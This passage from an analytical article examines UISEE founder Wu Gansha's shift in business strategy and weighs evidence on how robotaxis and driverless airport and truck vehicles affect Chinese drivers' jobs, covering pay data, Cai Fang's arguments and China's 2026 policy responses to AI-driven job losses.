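Wu did change his tone towards other companies over these years. When UISEE started, he published a manifesto warning the car industry that a new era was approaching fast and that a newcomer could overturn generations of success in a moment. He then visited carmakers and offered them a complete driving system. According to Tian, they saw UISEE as a small company that wanted to replace them, and many of the talks went badly.

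In 2020 orders and investment stopped coming in. Wu told Chedongxi that this was when he first realised the company might fail. UISEE later gave up building its own cars and running whole fleets, and chose to supply only the AI driver. Building cars and running fleets might have earned more, but they alarmed the companies UISEE wanted as customers. Tian compares the young Wu to an idealistic swordsman in a martial-arts novel and the older Wu to the hero's more worldly twin, who knows that skill alone is not enough.

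Nothing in the profile suggests that his view of workers changed in a similar way. Wu recalls only the hardships of founders, including one who thought of selling the office furniture to pay a few more wages. Drivers appear only as the safety operators whom Hong Kong wanted off its vehicles. Carmakers could make Wu reconsider by refusing to sign contracts, and to win them back he gave up part of his plan. Airport drivers do not decide which tractors their employer buys, so he had no commercial reason to reassure them.

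## Drivers' jobs in China since 2024: the evidence and the proposed responses

In the summer of 2024, taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan complained that robotaxis were taking their passengers. The cars belonged to Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Wu expects automation to reach taxis eventually, and the labour-shortage argument is weakest for taxi driving.

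### Cheap rides in Wuhan

CNN (2024) reported that the fleet had 500 cars and operated in an area where about half of Wuhan's people lived. Base fares started at 4 yuan, compared with 18 yuan for a taxi with a driver. Tan Yinliang, a professor at the China Europe International Business School, wrote that a 10-kilometre trip cost 4 to 16 yuan, too little for a taxi driver to cover the day's running costs.

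Fortune (2024) describes a robotaxi trip of almost 10 kilometres for which the passenger paid about 14 yuan, roughly a third of the full price, after a discount of almost 26 yuan from Baidu. Such discounted fares are poor evidence that a robotaxi was cheaper to run than a taxi.

The drivers still lost orders, though probably not very many. Sixth Tone, citing the local authorities, reported that a ride-hailing driver in Wuhan averaged 13.2 orders a day and a robotaxi completed up to 20. At those rates, 500 robotaxis could take the work of about 760 drivers, in a city with tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hailing cars. Reuters reported that the number of registered ride-hailing drivers in China had grown from 4.4 million to 7 million over the previous two years. If Wuhan followed the national trend, new human drivers had taken far more orders than the robotaxis had. City authorities had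 warned in May, before the dispute, that the trade was becoming oversaturated.

Some evidence suggests that robotaxis took existing passengers instead of attracting new ones. After several robotaxis in Wuhan stalled and blocked traffic, the fleet went out of service during an investigation, and taxi drivers got their work back. ChinaTechNews' *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), the source for this, summarizes a Guardian report and gives no figures.

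### A trade with too many drivers

China had issued 7.48 million ride-hailing licences by October 2024, but many holders do not drive. Huxiu's *广州Robotaxi实现单车盈利，网约车司机就业替代与政策应对议题升温* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that Guangzhou had issued about 390,000 licences by June 2026 and that about 108,000 drivers worked on an average day. If the same share applied nationally, about two million people would drive on an average day.

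The commentary also cites a survey of more than 5,400 drivers in 13 provinces by the China New Employment Forms Research Centre. Their average age was 39.8, 77% had started driving after losing other work, and 62.8% were the only person in their family with a job. Huxiu's contributor, who interviewed no drivers, warns against treating these percentages as national figures. Even so, the survey describes people who drive because other employers did not want them, which suggests a lack of jobs rather than a shortage of workers.

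Drivers' pay is consistent with this. In Yuxi, a small city in the south-west, a ride-hailing car brought in about 209 yuan a day in the first half of 2026, 7.9% less than in the previous six months. The driver had to pay the platform's commission, car rental and charging out of that. In Taizhou, drivers averaged seven hours online and 172 yuan a day, or about 25 yuan an hour before costs. Shenzhen and Guangzhou have also warned of too many drivers or too few orders.

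Robotaxis now rely less on discounts to compete in this market. Pony.ai's latest cars in Shenzhen each bring in 338 yuan a day from 23 orders, or just under 15 yuan an order. That is close to the 14 yuan that a Taizhou driver takes, although fares in the two cities are not strictly comparable. Huxiu reports that a robotaxi's daily revenue in Guangzhou covers depreciation, charging, repairs, insurance and remote support. Huxiu's list does not include software development, but once a company has paid for the software, it has a reason to put more cars on the road.

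### Airports, ports and trucks

Other driving jobs could be short of workers even if there are too many ride-hailing drivers. Driving a heavy truck requires a different licence, and few people may want to spend weeks away from home or work nights on an airport apron. Unfilled jobs and rising pay would be evidence of a shortage, and an ageing workforce would suggest a future one.

The accounts of UISEE's airport projects include no such figures. Wu has not published figures on the supply, age or pay of port drivers or long-distance truckers either, so the labour-shortage argument remains unproven for the heavy trucks UISEE plans to sell.

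Ride-hailing has a surplus of drivers, and many who earn about 200 yuan a day before costs would presumably consider a steadier job towing carts or driving trucks if an employer paid for the training. If an employer still cannot fill these jobs, the wages or conditions may be the reason.

### The best case for Wu

Higher wages would not make working on an airport apron safer or more comfortable. Wu told Ge about the winter cold and about summer ground temperatures of 60 to 70 degrees. There is a good case for taking people out of such work even if enough of them apply for it, provided they have other jobs to go to.

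Automation also comes slowly enough for employers to prepare. Wu told Cailianshe that UISEE began talking to Urumqi airport in 2020. Large-scale operation started five years later. An airport that stopped hiring tractor drivers at the beginning of such a project could make much of the reduction in drivers through retirements and resignations. Wu estimates that only a low single-digit percentage of airport vehicles drive themselves, which suggests that most airports still have that time. The estimate is less reassuring for Urumqi, where driverless tractors already do most of the cargo towing.

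Ageing could also help. Tan mentions a view that the number of taxi drivers may fall sharply within five to ten years as the population ages and young people choose other work, which would leave vacancies for machines to fill. But the average driver in the 13-province survey is about two decades from retirement. More drivers may leave by choice, since 38% of those in a separate 2025 survey cited by Huxiu planned to change occupation. Whether they can depends on whether other employers will hire them, and most ride-hailing drivers took up the work because they had lost a job.

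Wu's case is therefore reasonably strong for airports that plan ahead, and weak for ride-hailing.

### Why Cai Fang expects this wave to differ

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave three reasons for thinking that AI will affect jobs differently from earlier machines. The first is that AI can replace people in almost every occupation, so displaced workers have fewer other occupations to move into. The second is that AI is improving faster than earlier machines did. The third is that countries and companies feel they must win the race to develop AI, and the high cost of large models pushes them to recover the money by using less labour.

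Cai's evidence on speed is the weakest part of his argument. He notes that 180 years passed between a fake chess-playing machine of 1770 and Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, then 47 years until a computer beat the world chess champion, about 20 until one beat the best Go players, and only one year between the chatbot ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. These gaps depend heavily on which events he picks, and driving has taken much longer to automate than Wu and many others expected. Cai's point about breadth matters more to drivers, because someone who loses a driving job needs another occupation that has not been automated.

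Cai also argues that the people who get the new, more skilled jobs are usually not those who lost the old ones, and may even belong to a different generation. Displaced workers who don't get these jobs move into less productive, worse-paid and less secure work. Ride-hailing has been such a fallback for people leaving factories and failed businesses, so robotaxis threaten many drivers who have already made one such move.

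In June 2026 Cai wrote in Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's central training school, that AI combined with robots would increasingly displace manual workers on a large scale (translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*). He does not consider this inevitable and thinks AI could eventually create more jobs than it destroys. But companies profit immediately from replacing workers, while the benefits of creating jobs come later and go mostly to society. He wants the government to correct this with regulation and incentives that favour tools that help workers over those that replace them.

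Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that the internet's main value was to connect, while AI's strength is to replace. Wu drew a similar contrast in his 2016 talk. Zhang is less worried than Cai. He trusts the government to control the pace and expects tourism and other services to absorb many workers, though he doesn't estimate how many.

### How the proposed responses would reach a driver

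The labour ministry announced in January 2026 that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs (Li 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). In July, the ministry and three other government bodies promised to speed up work on a system for assessing AI's effect on employment, according to National Business Daily. In October, the State Council's General Office published the main policy, a set of opinions (意见), which are a form of guidance to ministries and local governments.

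The General Office wants AI introduced first in jobs that are hazardous or short of workers, and more cautiously in labour-intensive industries. Under this rule, UISEE could reasonably argue for using driverless vehicles on a frozen airport apron, but a robotaxi company would struggle to justify operating in Guangzhou. Yicai reported that in November an official of the national planning agency listed similar priorities, starting with dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining.

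Officials are also to assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects that could cause heavy job losses in fields where the state controls market entry. Robotaxis might well be covered, though the opinions do not name them. In other fields, the assessment is to depend on local circumstances. Driverless vehicles on closed sites generally need no permit, so an airport could probably replace its tractor drivers without a formal review.

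What a displaced driver would get depends largely on whether he or she has an employer.

| Response | Airport driver with an employment contract | Ride-hailing driver without one |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A public course, or a transfer within the company | A public course |
| Unemployment benefit | Yes, if insured | Often uninsured |
| Advance notice | From the employer, if it agrees | Nobody has a clear duty to give it |
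| Limits on dismissal | Can seek compensation | Has no dismissal to contest |
| Universal benefits | Yes | Yes |

Retraining has the most official support. Xinhua's *China Seeks to Cushion AI Impact on Jobs, Build Talent Strength* (2026) reports a campaign of subsidised training for more than 30 million people by 2027, and says that many robotaxi companies give former drivers priority for job openings. Its example is Zhang Chao, who monitors robotaxis from a control room in Beijing and reroutes them when a road closes. Zhang used to manage a car-leasing business, however, so the example does not show a driver moving into a robotaxi job.

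There would be too few of these jobs in any case. If one operator watches ten robotaxis and three shifts cover the day, ten cars need three operators. At 23 orders each, those cars do the work of about 17 drivers at Wuhan's 2024 average.

Unemployment support has a gap for ride-hailing drivers. The General Office promises prompt benefits to unemployed people who are insured. For gig workers, it encourages joining the urban employees' pension scheme and plans to extend a trial of work-injury cover, but it does not mention unemployment insurance. In 2025, Liu Qingfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company iFlytek and is a national legislator, proposed special insurance against job losses from AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs, both described in Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. The October opinions contain a milder version of the grace period. The government encourages companies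 to explore giving workers notice and helping them find other work, but sets no minimum notice period or penalty.

Limits on dismissal already have some legal force. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case in which a technology company had dismissed an employee because AI had taken over the job. The company argued that circumstances had changed materially since it signed the contract. The arbitrator rejected this argument because such a change must be unforeseeable, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The arbitrator ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan. The authorities said employers should first consider a new contract, retraining or a transfer.

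A tractor driver employed directly by an airport could use the same argument. A driver supplied by a labour-dispatch agency would find that harder to do. Stephen G. notes that companies also avoid the rules by using short contracts or not replacing people who leave. Many workers never go to arbitration because they fear that a record of it will deter future employers.

Lü Guoquan of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions has pointed to stronger measures abroad. One would stop a company from replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one post. Others would make companies spend part of their savings on training, or pay an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% towards unemployment benefits. If Urumqi's cargo-tractor drivers counted as one post, the 30% cap would probably have prevented the airport from automating so much of their work, unless most of them had left voluntarily. None of these measures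 appears in the October opinions.

Generous support for drivers would be expensive. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each. The same amount per person for two million ride-hailing drivers would come to roughly 154 billion yuan. Local governments were expected to contribute similar sums for the coal workers, and Stephen G. doubts they could do so again, because many are deep in debt.

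Cai would prefer to make benefits less conditional. He suggests a basic pension for all older people, whether or not they have paid in, a broader minimum living allowance and a gradual move from minimum wages to living wages. He argues that it is becoming too difficult to decide who deserves help because of AI. Ride-hailing supports this argument, since a driver whose takings fall from 230 to 210 yuan a day cannot tell how much of the loss is due to robotaxis and how much to other drivers, and neither could a benefits office. But a pension would not help a 40-year-old with a car loan, who would have to rely on the living allowance.

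### Wu's silence on policy

Wu has made no known public remarks since 2019 on inequality, income support, retraining displaced drivers or moving them into remote supervision. He also has no known proposal for regulating automation to protect jobs. He may have addressed these subjects in some of his many talks and interviews, and he could have raised them privately as an adviser to Beijing's government. The lack of known remarks is not evidence that he opposes any of these measures.
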